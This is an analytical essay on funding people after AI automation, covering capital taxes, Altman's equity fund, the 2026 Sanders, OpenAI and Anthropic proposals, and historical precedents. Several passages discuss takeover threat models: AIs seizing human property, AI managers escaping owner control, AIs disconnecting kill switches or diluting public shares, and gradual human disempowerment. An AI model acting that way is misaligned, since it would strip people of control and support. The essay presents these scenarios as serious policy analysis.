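Even a worldwide tax on capital could fall on workers instead of the owners of capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) points out that savers can avoid the tax without moving abroad, by saving less. He assumes that people save only if they expect a certain return after tax, perhaps 3 to 5 percent. If the tax pushes the return below that, they spend their money instead, and companies have fewer machines. This scarcity raises the return before tax until it is high enough to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

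For example, suppose savers require a 4 percent return after tax, capital earns 40 percent of income, and e is 1. A 20 percent tax on income from capital raises the return they need before tax to 5 percent. In the long run, the capital stock shrinks by 31 percent and wages fall by 14 percent. For every $100 the economy used to produce, workers lose $8.30 in wages and the tax raises $6.90, so workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

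Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the capital stock shrinks when the government taxes capital. So the conditions that would make capital accumulate fastest would also make it most sensitive to a tax.

This is a good reason not to tax capital heavily while most people still live on wages, but it is a much weaker objection once machines do nearly all the work. If there are no wages, the tax can't reduce them. If capital returns 100 percent a year, a 50 percent tax still leaves savers with a 50 percent return, at least ten times what Albrecht thinks they require. They would keep building machines, though more slowly. People would then have to weigh income now against income later, as in Korinek and Lockwood's model.

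Albrecht also doubts that labour's share would ever reach zero. Unless machines can replace people perfectly, that would require capital to keep growing for ever, and each new machine would have to earn enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, every machine has to earn 33 percent of its value a year, however many already exist. Albrecht thinks capital's share is more likely to level off, perhaps at 70 or 80 percent.

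That would still leave workers with 20 or 30 percent of a much larger economy, and a government could tax wages as well as capital. But Trammell and Patel's warning would apply even if capital's share stayed below 100 percent. At 80 percent, someone with no capital would depend entirely on what they could earn by working, and wealth would account for most of the economic differences between people.

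### Whether it matters who owns a galaxy

Some of the essay's critics do not mind extreme inequality of wealth. Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tom Holden thinks only differences in consumption matter. A person who owns a thousand factories but never spends the profits lives no better than their neighbours. Holden would therefore tax spending, as Korinek and Lockwood would in their first stage.

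Trammell and Patel partly agree. In a note added in January 2026, they accept that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would cause no waste in a simple economy where output depends only on capital. But the tax would do little to spread ownership. Suppose someone with $1 billion earns a 100 percent return in a year and spends $1.25 million, including a 25 percent sales tax. That person pays $250,000 in tax, 0.025 percent of the year's income, and reinvests almost all the rest.

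Mowshowitz would gladly accept a world in which he was a thousand times richer and never aged, while other people owned galaxies. He takes one argument against inequality seriously: rich people can turn wealth into political power, and might then cut the payments everyone else lives on. A small gap in living standards would not prevent this, because the power comes from money the rich have not spent.

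Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, argues that money will buy more power after AI replaces workers than it does now. Today a rich person with a goal has to find talented people and persuade them to help, and often fails. AI talent could be copied and rented by the hour. People who start with nothing would lose the usual ways to rise, such as founding a company, and governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed.

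*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises his case as a prediction that inequality will freeze. If everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and nobody changes rank. This prediction is milder than that of Trammell and Patel, who expect thrifty people and large investors to keep pulling ahead. Under either prediction, a person who started with nothing would still own nothing a century later unless someone gave them something.

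Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if nobody needed human workers. People might keep political power because they could do great damage if the state ignored them. AI researcher Jan Kulveit replies in a comment on the essay that threats such as engineered diseases endanger people far more than they endanger a government run by machines. If the threats worked, the government would have a strong motive to reduce or confine the population. Kulveit's objection seems right, and it leaves the essay without a convincing account of why voters would stay in charge long enough to pass the taxes it proposes.

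### Whether people would stay the owners

Mowshowitz agrees that the essay's conclusion follows from its premises, and calls this "basic math". His complaint is that the most important premises are unstated. They include these:

- The world continues to support human life.
- People remain the main owners of capital.
- People can still make sensible investment decisions when AIs are far more intelligent than they are.
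- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.
- A human government can impose taxes that owners actually pay.

He finds it odd that an essay recommending heavy wealth taxes relies on permanent property rights, since such a tax mildly overrides them. If the law let AIs own property, he expects they would end up with nearly all of it, because they would be the best investors. They might also agree among themselves to take what humans had left while respecting one another's claims, as ems could in Hanson's scenario. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on a legal title against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

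People could lose their position even if no one stole their capital. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares them to the landowning aristocrats who controlled most capital and most governments before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats should have been well placed to buy the new factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their power, in many countries peacefully.

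Beren, who writes a blog on AI, gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories, and landowners did not know which factories would succeed. New companies captured most of the growth and often needed little outside money, so even someone who owned a share of every existing business would have missed much of it. Landowners also could not charge each tenant the highest rent they could pay, because they did not know how much a factory on their land would earn. AIs running new businesses would likewise know more than human investors about what those businesses could earn, and could build up their own capital from what the investors failed to collect.

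Even small losses to newcomers compound. If newcomers take 1 percent of all wealth in each round of investment, the original owners hold half after 69 rounds. If newcomers take half in each round, the original owners hold less than 0.1 percent after ten. Beren thinks existing owners now capture less than half of new value, and that faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

The comparison with aristocrats supports only part of the fear. The aristocrats' share of wealth collapsed, but many of their descendants live better than any medieval lord. Beren, like Hanson, expects people to grow richer for a long time even as their share shrinks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a small fraction of people would by default keep capital that earned them a large income. But the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats needed the same courts and property laws to protect their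 own factories, whereas AIs might not need a legal system that included humans.

People could also lose control while they still legally owned everything. Beren points out that shareholders already have little influence over managers, who know far more about the company and care more about each decision. AI managers would think faster than the owners and could coordinate. To prevent this, he would ban AIs that can copy themselves, trade and pursue long-term goals without human direction. He sees little commercial demand for such AIs, though companies have since begun selling agents that spend money on their users' behalf.

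In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) makes a similar criticism of economists in general and names Trammell's essay as an example. A property right is often just a row in a database kept by a company or a government. Kulveit argues that economists who take its enforcement for granted have assumed an answer to the hardest question about an AI economy. If an analysis makes ten such assumptions and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent.

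That figure is too pessimistic if the assumptions tend to be true together. If courts still protect human shareholders, then probably governments can still collect taxes and people still understand roughly what their companies do. For the same reason, the assumptions could all fail together, and inherited capital and taxes on it would then stop supporting people at the same time. Mowshowitz thinks that if people keep control, a very small tax would be enough for everyone alive to live in great comfort, including those who own nothing.

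## Giving citizens shares instead of payments: Altman's equity fund and its successors

A government could collect tax in shares instead of money and give the shares to everyone. People would then own part of an AI economy even if they had no inheritance or savings.

Moravec recounts that James Albus, a roboticist who worked for the American government, suggested in the 1980s that all citizens should hold stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Albus was still promoting "peoples' capitalism" in *Path to a Better World* (2011). According to the blog post *People's Capitalism*, the book proposes that the government give everyone credit to set up a personal investment fund.

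A fund bought on credit supports its owner only if it earns more than the loan costs. Someone who borrowed $100,000 at 3 percent interest and earned 5 percent on it would keep $2,000 a year. They would also have to buy their shares from the current owners, at a price that already reflected the profits investors expected from automation, whereas a tax payable in shares transfers ownership without a purchase.

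### Redoing Altman's sum

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed such a tax. Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute both to all citizens over 18. Altman forecast that a decade later each adult would get about $13,500 a year, which is almost exactly what his assumptions give.

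| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly levy of 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Payment to each of 250 million adults | $8,500 in shares | $5,100 in cash | $13,600 |

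The 15 percent fall looks too small. Suppose a plot of land earns $5 a year and buyers want a 5 percent return, so they pay $100 for it. With a 2.5 percent levy, the $5 has to cover both the return and the levy, which together come to 7.5 percent of the price, so buyers would pay $67. If land and shares both fell by a third, the payment would be about $10,700.

Share prices have so far risen faster than Altman forecast. To be on track to double in ten years, they needed to rise by about 39 percent by the end of 2025, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen by roughly 70 percent. Altman also expected technology to make goods so cheap that $13,500 would buy far more than in 2021, but American consumer prices have since risen by more than a fifth.

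Altman would phase the levy in, reaching the full rate only once GDP had grown by 50 percent. He noted that the last such rise took 13 years and expected the next to come much faster once AI arrived. He must have been measuring GDP in current dollars, since output grew by only about a quarter over those years after inflation. Between early 2021 and late 2025, GDP rose by more than a third in current dollars, but by only about 14 percent after inflation. Rising prices could therefore trigger the full levy without much real growth. Even if growth stayed at 4.3 percent a year, real output would take almost ten years to grow by half.

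The fund would pay far more in an economy that doubled every year. The levy on companies alone would pay each adult $4,250 at 2021 values, after the 15 percent fall. If company values doubled along with output, the payment would exceed $30,000 after three years and keep rising, because the levy takes a fixed share of the companies' value.

### What a levy in shares does to ownership

Suppose a company has 1 million shares. To give the fund a 2.5 percent stake, it issues about 25,600 new ones. Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but those shares now represent 97.5 percent of the company. If the company does this every year, the original owners hold 0.975^10 of it, or about 78 percent, after ten years and about half after 27.

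The company doesn't need cash to pay the levy, because it can issue new shares. The Roosevelt Institute (2024), which wants to finance reparations with a levy of this kind, points out that listed companies issue shares routinely. It calculates that a 1.9 percent levy on all companies listed in the United States would raise over $1 trillion.

If Altman's levy covered all listed companies and nobody sold any shares, the poorest half of American households would own about 12 percent of the stock after ten years, up from 1 percent. The richest 1 percent would own about 42 percent, down from 54 percent.

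But people without wages would have to sell their shares. Altman would stop them from selling future payments or borrowing against them, but would let them use what they had already received as they liked. If everyone sold their new shares to the old owners each year, the old owners would pay 2.5 percent of the company's value and own all of it again. The levy would then work just like a cash tax on capital.

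Altman proposes taxing shares instead of profits mainly because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them abroad. A company that reinvested its whole surplus would still owe shares, and the public would collect its part of the profits when the company eventually paid them out. Nobody has to agree on what a large company is worth to calculate the tax, because it is 2.5 percent of the company's shares, whatever their price.

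Shareholders can be cheated in some of the same ways as tax collectors, though. A founder who controlled one company could make it sell AI services cheaply to a second company that the founder owned outright. Altman's argument that everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise is true of small shareholders, but this founder would gain more from the second company.

Altman admits that companies would be tempted to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, since later levies wouldn't apply to money already paid out. They might also stay private or move abroad. He would let large private companies build up a debt in shares for a limited time, and settle in cash if they never went public. He would also tax companies based abroad if enough of their revenue came from America. This revenue test would be less effective if AI companies came to sell mainly to one another, as they might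 in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage.

### Proposals from 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger levy in June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make each large AI company issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of it. A company with 1 million shares would issue another million. If it later issued shares to anyone else, it would have to give the Treasury the same number, so the public would still own half. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including from data centres, chips and advanced robots.

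In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people. Paying everyone $30,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund 29 times as large. If AI companies doubled in value every year, the fund would reach that size in about five years.

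Finding the cash for payouts could be difficult because the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. The money would have to come mainly from dividends, and fast-growing companies often pay none. The payout is also a percentage of the fund's market value, so if the fund lost half its value, people would lose half their payment, even though Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI companies lost value.

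The threshold gives companies a strong reason to stay below it. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. The bill counts companies under common control together, so an owner could not avoid the tax by splitting a company in two. Critics told The Center Square that owners might move their companies abroad instead. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

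OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. AI companies would supply part of the money, according to The Next Web (2026), and the fund would invest in AI firms and businesses that adopt AI. It would pay the returns directly to citizens, much as Alaska does with its oil fund. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticizes "vague mechanisms". OpenAI describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory".

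A more specific offer emerged in July, when Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company and wanted other AI companies to do the same. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, no other company had indicated that it would take part.

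*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $850 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 per American, and a 5 percent annual payout would give each person about $6 a year. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration, which was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in those decisions.

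Anthropic would start with personal accounts. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, recommends different policies for different levels of unemployment. At around 5 percent, the government would open its existing investment accounts to more people and let them hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* explains that workers whose jobs are exposed to AI would qualify and could withdraw money while they changed careers. Anthropic considers basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity only for unprecedented unemployment. Starting the accounts early makes sense because people who buy shares before a boom gain the most from it. Anthropic also promised $350 million for research and fellowships, but none of it is for the accounts.

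### How much control each plan gives people

Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts, Tom's Hardware reports. One reason to prefer equity, even to cash of equal value, is that shares could give people more say over the machines that support them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they offer, from least to most.

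| Arrangement | How people could influence the companies |
|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts from the rich | Not at all |
| Basic income | By electing politicians who tax and regulate companies operating in their country |
| Public wealth fund | Also through the state's votes as a shareholder, wherever a company moves |
| Personal capital | By voting their own shares, without relying on the state to do it |
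| Personal capital with "kill switches" | By directing, shutting down or destroying the machines they own |

The ranking is rough because a public fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of scattered shareholders could, and personal shares might carry no votes at all. Sanders's fund would be one of the more aggressive. A seven-member commission would vote its shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed, and the directors could put public safety or workers' welfare above profit.

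The argument for control starts from the history of strikes. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed educated workers in cities, who could organise and strike. Striking gives people no power if nobody needs their work, but kill switches would let them turn off machines instead. Trammell and Ho present the switches as an extreme illustration of the principle, and warn that building a means of destruction into vital infrastructure could be immensely dangerous.

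The switches might not give people power for long. AIs that maintained the machines could disconnect the switches. If the stock of machines doubled every year and the new ones had no switches, people could turn off half of all machines after one year and only about a thousandth after ten.

Shares have a similar weakness. The levy works by issuing new shares, and whoever controlled a company could issue more to dilute the public's stake. If citizens owned 22 percent of a company and its managers issued themselves nine new shares for every existing one, the citizens' stake would fall to 2.2 percent. Courts can prevent this today, and Sanders's matching rule would too, but only if someone could force the company to obey. An indifferent AI running the company would have no more reason to respect that rule than to pay a tax.

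### The case for cash

People who value control could buy it with a cash income. Trammell and Ho point out that recipients could choose voting shares, cheaper shares without votes, or something they could control directly, such as a family farm. Others could spend the money and trust that the next payment would come. Cash payments also need not depend on how well a few AI companies do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026).

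Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital anyway. People who are used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from domination by the very rich, so individuals deciding only for themselves would buy too little capital. A large public fund could also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and buy into private companies that are closed to them.

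The last two reasons seem stronger than the first. A government could deal with poor saving by paying people every month, but monthly payments would not stop a few owners from gaining control of that government.

Trammell and Ho think the fear that a basic income would not last may be "too fatalistic". Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose work employers value little. The rich also help enforce these payments on one another, since each keeps paying tax to avoid being pursued by courts and inspectors that the others' taxes fund. This arrangement could last even if nobody needed the recipients' work, but a group of owners powerful enough to agree on new terms among themselves could end it.

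## Groups already supported by other people's work

Some large groups already live on income that other people's work produces. Qatar's citizens, Alaska's residents, Japan's samurai and pensioners in rich democracies each received payments that someone else could end. The payments to Qataris and pensioners have lasted, Alaska's have shrunk, and the samurai lost theirs within ten years of a change of government.

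### Citizens of Qatar

Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to make most people rich, and they compare humanity's future to life as a citizen of Qatar. Moravec similarly pointed to the Gulf states. Qatari citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month, and most welfare benefits go only to citizens. Foreigners made up 2.11 million of Qatar's 2.24 million workers in 2024, or 94.3 percent, according to official survey figures in GLMM's *Qatar*.

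Still, about 127,000 Qatari citizens are in the workforce, and 70 percent of them work in government departments. These secure jobs are one way the state shares out its wealth. Private companies employ only about 10,000 citizens, alongside 1.77 million foreigners. According to DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, Qatar is trying to make its citizens more productive and private jobs more attractive to them, but faces obstacles that will be hard to overcome.

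Most of Qatar's wealth comes from natural gas, which the state owns and exports. Qatar does not tax wages, so foreigners support the citizens mainly by running the gas industry and the rest of the economy at low cost. The citizens are therefore more like owners of scarce land than people who live off a tax on robots.

Foreign workers in Qatar outnumber citizen workers by about 17 to 1, but they can't change the terms they work under. They can't vote or form trade unions, and very few ever become citizens. Their permission to live in Qatar depends on having a job there. The government can deport anyone who organises a strike, and employers can hire a replacement from a poorer country. Many workers also have a lot to lose, because even a low wage in Qatar can be far more than they would earn at home. Their conditions have improved somewhat, though the main benefits still go to citizens. DG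 Trésor reports that reforms supported by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, have strengthened migrant workers' rights.

So a small group can live well for decades on the work of a much larger one, as long as its government is stronger than any workers who might challenge it. Foreigners fill 47 percent of the jobs in government departments, and the state could hardly run without them, but the ruling family and other citizens command the army and police and control the border. In an AI economy, people could not deport AIs that refused to work if AIs also guarded the border.

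### Alaska's oil dividend

In 1976 Alaskans voted to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay every eligible resident, including children, a yearly dividend. Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026) calculates that someone who collected every dividend up to 2026 would have received about $54,000, an average of $1,200 a year.

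A formula in state law set the dividend from 1983 to 2015. Then oil prices fell and the state ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend, cutting it from about $2,052 to $1,022. McCabe recounts in *How does the PFD belong to you?* that the Alaska Supreme Court later ruled that the constitution does not guarantee a dividend. The formula is still law, but legislators now choose the amount each year.

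| Year | Dividend under the formula, or as the governor proposed | Dividend paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | more than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2023 | about $3,900 | $1,312 |
| 2025 | about $3,900 | $1,000 |

The figures for 2017 come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), and those for 2023 from the Juneau Empire. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). In 2026 the state paid $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

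Both politics and the budget affect the size of Alaska's dividend. Brooks (2025), in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, notes that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, an election year when oil prices were high, and less than half that a year later.

The fund held $83 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), or about $138,000 for each of some 600,000 recipients. That year's dividend took only 0.7 percent of the fund. But Brooks reports that the fund also pays for 50 to 60 percent of the state's operations in an ordinary year. Under a 2018 rule, the state draws a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year for services and dividends together. A 5 percent draw would be about $6,900 per recipient, so a $1,000 dividend leaves most of the money for schools, health care and other services.

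Alaskans therefore still benefit from money that no longer reaches them as cash. Their own elected representatives cut the payments, in a state with no income tax, where the main alternatives were to introduce new taxes, spend savings or cut services. The fund's principal, the money originally paid into it, survived the same crisis because the state constitution forbids legislators to spend it. The constitution protected the principal better than the formula in ordinary law protected the payments, though that protection still depended on legislators obeying the courts.

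Dorrell writes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment raised just over 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024. Sanders and OpenAI propose public wealth funds that would pay dividends, but if wages collapsed, legislators would have a strong reason to use the funds' income to replace the lost tax revenue instead.

### Japan's samurai

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors and, with their families, made up about 5 percent of the population. For more than 250 years, local lords paid them a stipend that passed from father to son. Most of that period was peaceful, so many samurai worked as officials. In 1868 a group of mostly lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler. Their new government abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and took over the stipends of about 400,000 households. *Making reform and stability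 compatible with each other* (Yamada 2021) puts the cost of these stipends at more than 30 percent of state spending, and *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang 2023) puts it at between a quarter and a third.

The new leaders wanted the money for industry and a modern army. They also needed the samurai less and less as soldiers after they began conscripting commoners in 1873. They started taxing the stipends the same year, according to Samurai Archives. That December they offered samurai with small stipends a buyout worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8 percent interest. Sakeda and Akita report in *The Samurai Disestablished* that 94,656 samurai accepted within three years.

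In 1876 the government forced all the others to exchange their stipends for bonds. Richer samurai got worse terms. The table uses Basco and Tang's figures to show some of the rates for hereditary stipends. Multiplying the value of the bonds by the interest rate gives the new yearly income.

| Old yearly income | Value of bonds, in years of old income | Interest rate | New income as a share of the old |
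|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 yen | 14 | 7% | 98% |
| 75 to 100 yen | 11.5 | 7% | 81% |
| 200 to 250 yen | 10.25 | 6% | 62% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 yen | 7.5 | 5% | 38% |
| 70,000 yen or more | 5 | 5% | 25% |

At the 8 percent interest the government offered in 1873, a permanent income of 100 yen a year was worth 1,250 yen. The richest samurai got 500 yen in bonds for each 100 yen of yearly income, and those bonds paid only 25 yen a year. For them this was expropriation, although the government could reply that the stipends had been pay for a service it no longer wanted. The poorest got close to a fair price, but their incomes were already tiny. Yamada says the interest was too little for most households to live on, and high inflation soon reduced what it could buy.

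Four major revolts broke out within a year. More than 30,000 former samurai joined the largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, which lasted eight months. The government issued 27 million yen in new paper money to help pay for the war, according to *Satsuma Rebellion of 1877*. Basco and Tang report that the state's yearly payments had fallen from 34.6 million yen to 12.8 million. The new money equalled about 15 months of the savings from that cut. But the rebels lost, and the government never restored the stipends.

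Most samurai stayed out of the revolts, partly because the government had found positions for many who might have led them. Yamada cites an estimate that about 30 percent of former samurai found work with the new government, where they at first held nearly 80 percent of public jobs. Others became teachers or borrowed from the government to start businesses, though only 46 percent of the 342 state-backed ventures in one survey made money. The former lords kept their private wealth and received pensions and titles. Many were relieved to give up their domains, because more than three quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue.

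The bonds also gave samurai a reason to keep the peace. In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Saumitra Jha points out that samurai would have lost most of their bonds' value if the government had fallen. Banks could use the bonds as capital, and the number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. By 1879 samurai had supplied 76 percent of these banks' capital. A default would then have hurt the banks and everyone who relied on them. The government repaid the last of the bonds in 1906. Hanson's advice that ems and humans should hold shares in the same funds relies on a similar effect.

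The exchange itself, though, is strong evidence against Hanson's argument that ems would leave human property alone to protect their own legal and financial system. Japan's leaders took most of the income of the richest samurai and built a modern financial system in the same few years. Stock exchanges opened in Tokyo and Osaka in 1878. Merchants had little reason to fear for their own property, because they had never received stipends.

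Other rulers have been just as selective about whose property they seized. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540, took their land and sold much of it to buyers who trusted the Crown to respect their new titles. When Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority in 1972 and seized its businesses, the economy suffered badly, largely because the owners had been running those businesses. Human owners in an AI economy would be more like the monks, since production would not suffer if they lost their property.

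Some samurai agreed that the stipends should end. Abei Iwane, who fought local officials for permission to give up his own, wrote that anyone with an unearned income "deprives someone in his country of a day's labor". Sakeda and Akita say that only 10 to 20 percent of samurai in Abei's area were willing to give up theirs. Abei expected the others to find new pride in working for a living, but an inspector who visited another region in 1882 found that most samurai there had no work and were increasingly cold and hungry.

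### Pensioners in rich democracies

American pensioners have no better legal guarantee of their Social Security payments than Alaskans have of their dividend. Social Security costs about 5 percent of GDP each year, and most of the money goes to retired people. Workers pay into it throughout their careers, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that this gives them no property right to a pension. Congress could reduce or abolish the payments by passing a law.

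Congress has mostly avoided cutting the Social Security pensions of people who already receive them. In 1983, when the program was close to running out of money, Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the change affected only people who were then 45 or younger. Governments under more pressure have cut the pensions of people who had already retired. Greece did so repeatedly after 2010, because it could no longer borrow enough to pay them.

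Pensioners vote in large numbers, and today's workers have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves.

Barnett and colleagues see pensions as part of the long rise in social spending, and they also point to children. Farm and factory machines made child labour unnecessary, and societies responded by banning it and sending children to school. This is some evidence that people need not be useful to receive support, because children have no vote and produce almost nothing while they are at school. The evidence is limited, though, because parents vote on their children's behalf and governments expected schooling to produce better workers and soldiers.

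### Whether states neglect people they do not need

Two essays from 2025 predict that the support would not last. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments have served people partly because they needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out government decisions. That need gives governments reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. It also gives people power, because they can refuse to do these things. If AIs took over the work, governments would lose those reasons and people would lose that power, perhaps through many small changes that each seemed sensible at the time.

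*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. Rulers who get their money from oil can neglect schools and hospitals without losing revenue, and many have done so. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government and large company in a similar position. The change would be large even in democracies with varied economies. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment provide 46 percent of government revenue in the United Kingdom and two thirds in the United States.

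Barnett and colleagues, like Trammell and Ho, point to the payments that rich countries already make to people who don't work. These payments are weaker evidence than they seem, because no modern state has yet had to decide what to do with a whole population it did not need. In all of those countries, most working-age adults still have jobs and pay taxes, and they vote for payments to their parents, their disabled relatives and their future selves.

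The precedents do allow a rough test of whether usefulness or political influence protects people better.

| Group | Did the state need their work or taxes? | Could they influence the state? | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatari citizens | Only a little | Yes, through government posts and ties to the ruling family | Generous benefits for decades |
| Foreign workers in Qatar | Yes | Hardly at all | Wages, but few benefits |
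| Samurai after 1873 | As officials, but less and less as soldiers | Only those in government | Bonds, which paid many of them much less than their stipends |
| Alaskans | Their work, but not an income tax | Yes, by voting | A smaller dividend, and public services |
| Pensioners | Hardly at all | Yes, by voting | Payments that grew over many decades |

Influence seems to matter more than work. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar but receive little, because an employer can replace any one of them, while citizens receive a great deal. Five groups are too few to establish a general rule, but they are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a state supports people only while it needs their work.

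A more careful version of the argument still holds. People who are easy to replace need some other source of influence, such as votes, weapons or relatives in government. Qatari citizens have kept their influence because they hold the most important posts in the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AIs would gradually take over posts like these, because people would be slower and less capable, and governments that relied on them would fall behind their rivals. Votes might not make up for the loss, since an election gives voters influence only if officials and soldiers obey the winner.

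### How far the comparison with AIs goes

In all these cases, leaders relied on other people to carry out their decisions. A government that wanted to let its pensioners starve would have to give orders to police officers and officials whose own parents were pensioners. Japan's leaders knew the people they were depriving and came from the same class, which may help explain why they offered bonds, loans and jobs as well as sending an army. AIs might have no such ties to the people they supported, and a leader who commanded obedient AIs would not need anyone else's consent.

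The samurai could also work. Many became officials, teachers or bankers, and others could at least look for a job. If human work had lost its market value, someone whose $30,000 pension was cut on the same terms as the richest samurai's would have $7,500 a year and no way to earn the rest. Revolt would also be less of a threat. The rebels of 1877 lost after eight months of fighting, even though the conscripts they faced were no stronger or cleverer than they were.

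The precedents may be too gloomy in some ways. The people who build AIs can try to give them goals that include human welfare, whereas nobody could design Japan's leaders to want to keep paying the samurai. Qatar has to control its foreign workers, who have families and ambitions of their own, through permits and the threat of deportation. An AI that wanted people to live well would not need such control. The precedents are most relevant to an AI with goals of its own, which would probably have more power over people than any of these governments had.

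Fixed payments would also become a much smaller burden in a fast-growing AI economy than they were in Japan, where stipends took about 30 percent of the budget. Basco and Tang's figures show Japanese output rising by about 35 percent between 1874 and 1890. If the budget had grown at the same rate and the stipends had stayed fixed, they would still have taken about 22 percent of it in 1890. If output and the budget had instead doubled every year, the stipends would have fallen from 30 percent of the budget to 0.03 percent in ten years. Japan's leaders ended the stipends because they wanted the money for other things, and ending payments that small would have freed almost no money.

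## Whether AIs would pay because the cost is tiny: Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks an AI that does not care about people has no reason to pay for them, however little it costs. In his view, such small payments would not be safe just because the AI would gain so little by stopping them.

### The tax as a delay

In an economy that grows this fast, a small tax works like a short delay. Suppose AIs double their capital every year by reinvesting all their income. A 1 percent tax on that income leaves them with 1.99 times their starting capital after a year, and they complete the doubling about 2.6 days late. After 20 years they own about 9.5 percent less than they would have without the tax (0.995^20 is about 0.905), which puts them 53 days behind.

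| Tax on income | Delay per year | Capital lost after 20 years | Total delay after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 days | 64% | 18 months |
| 1% | 2.6 days | 9.5% | 53 days |
| 0.0024% | 9 minutes | 0.024% | 3 hours |

The lowest rate in the table is what a $30,000 pension for everyone would require in year 20 if the economy doubled every year. The pension takes a smaller share of income each year, so the total delay has a fixed limit. AIs that began paying it in year 10, at 2.4 percent, would fall about 13 days behind in total, even if they paid it forever.

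### Arnault's $77

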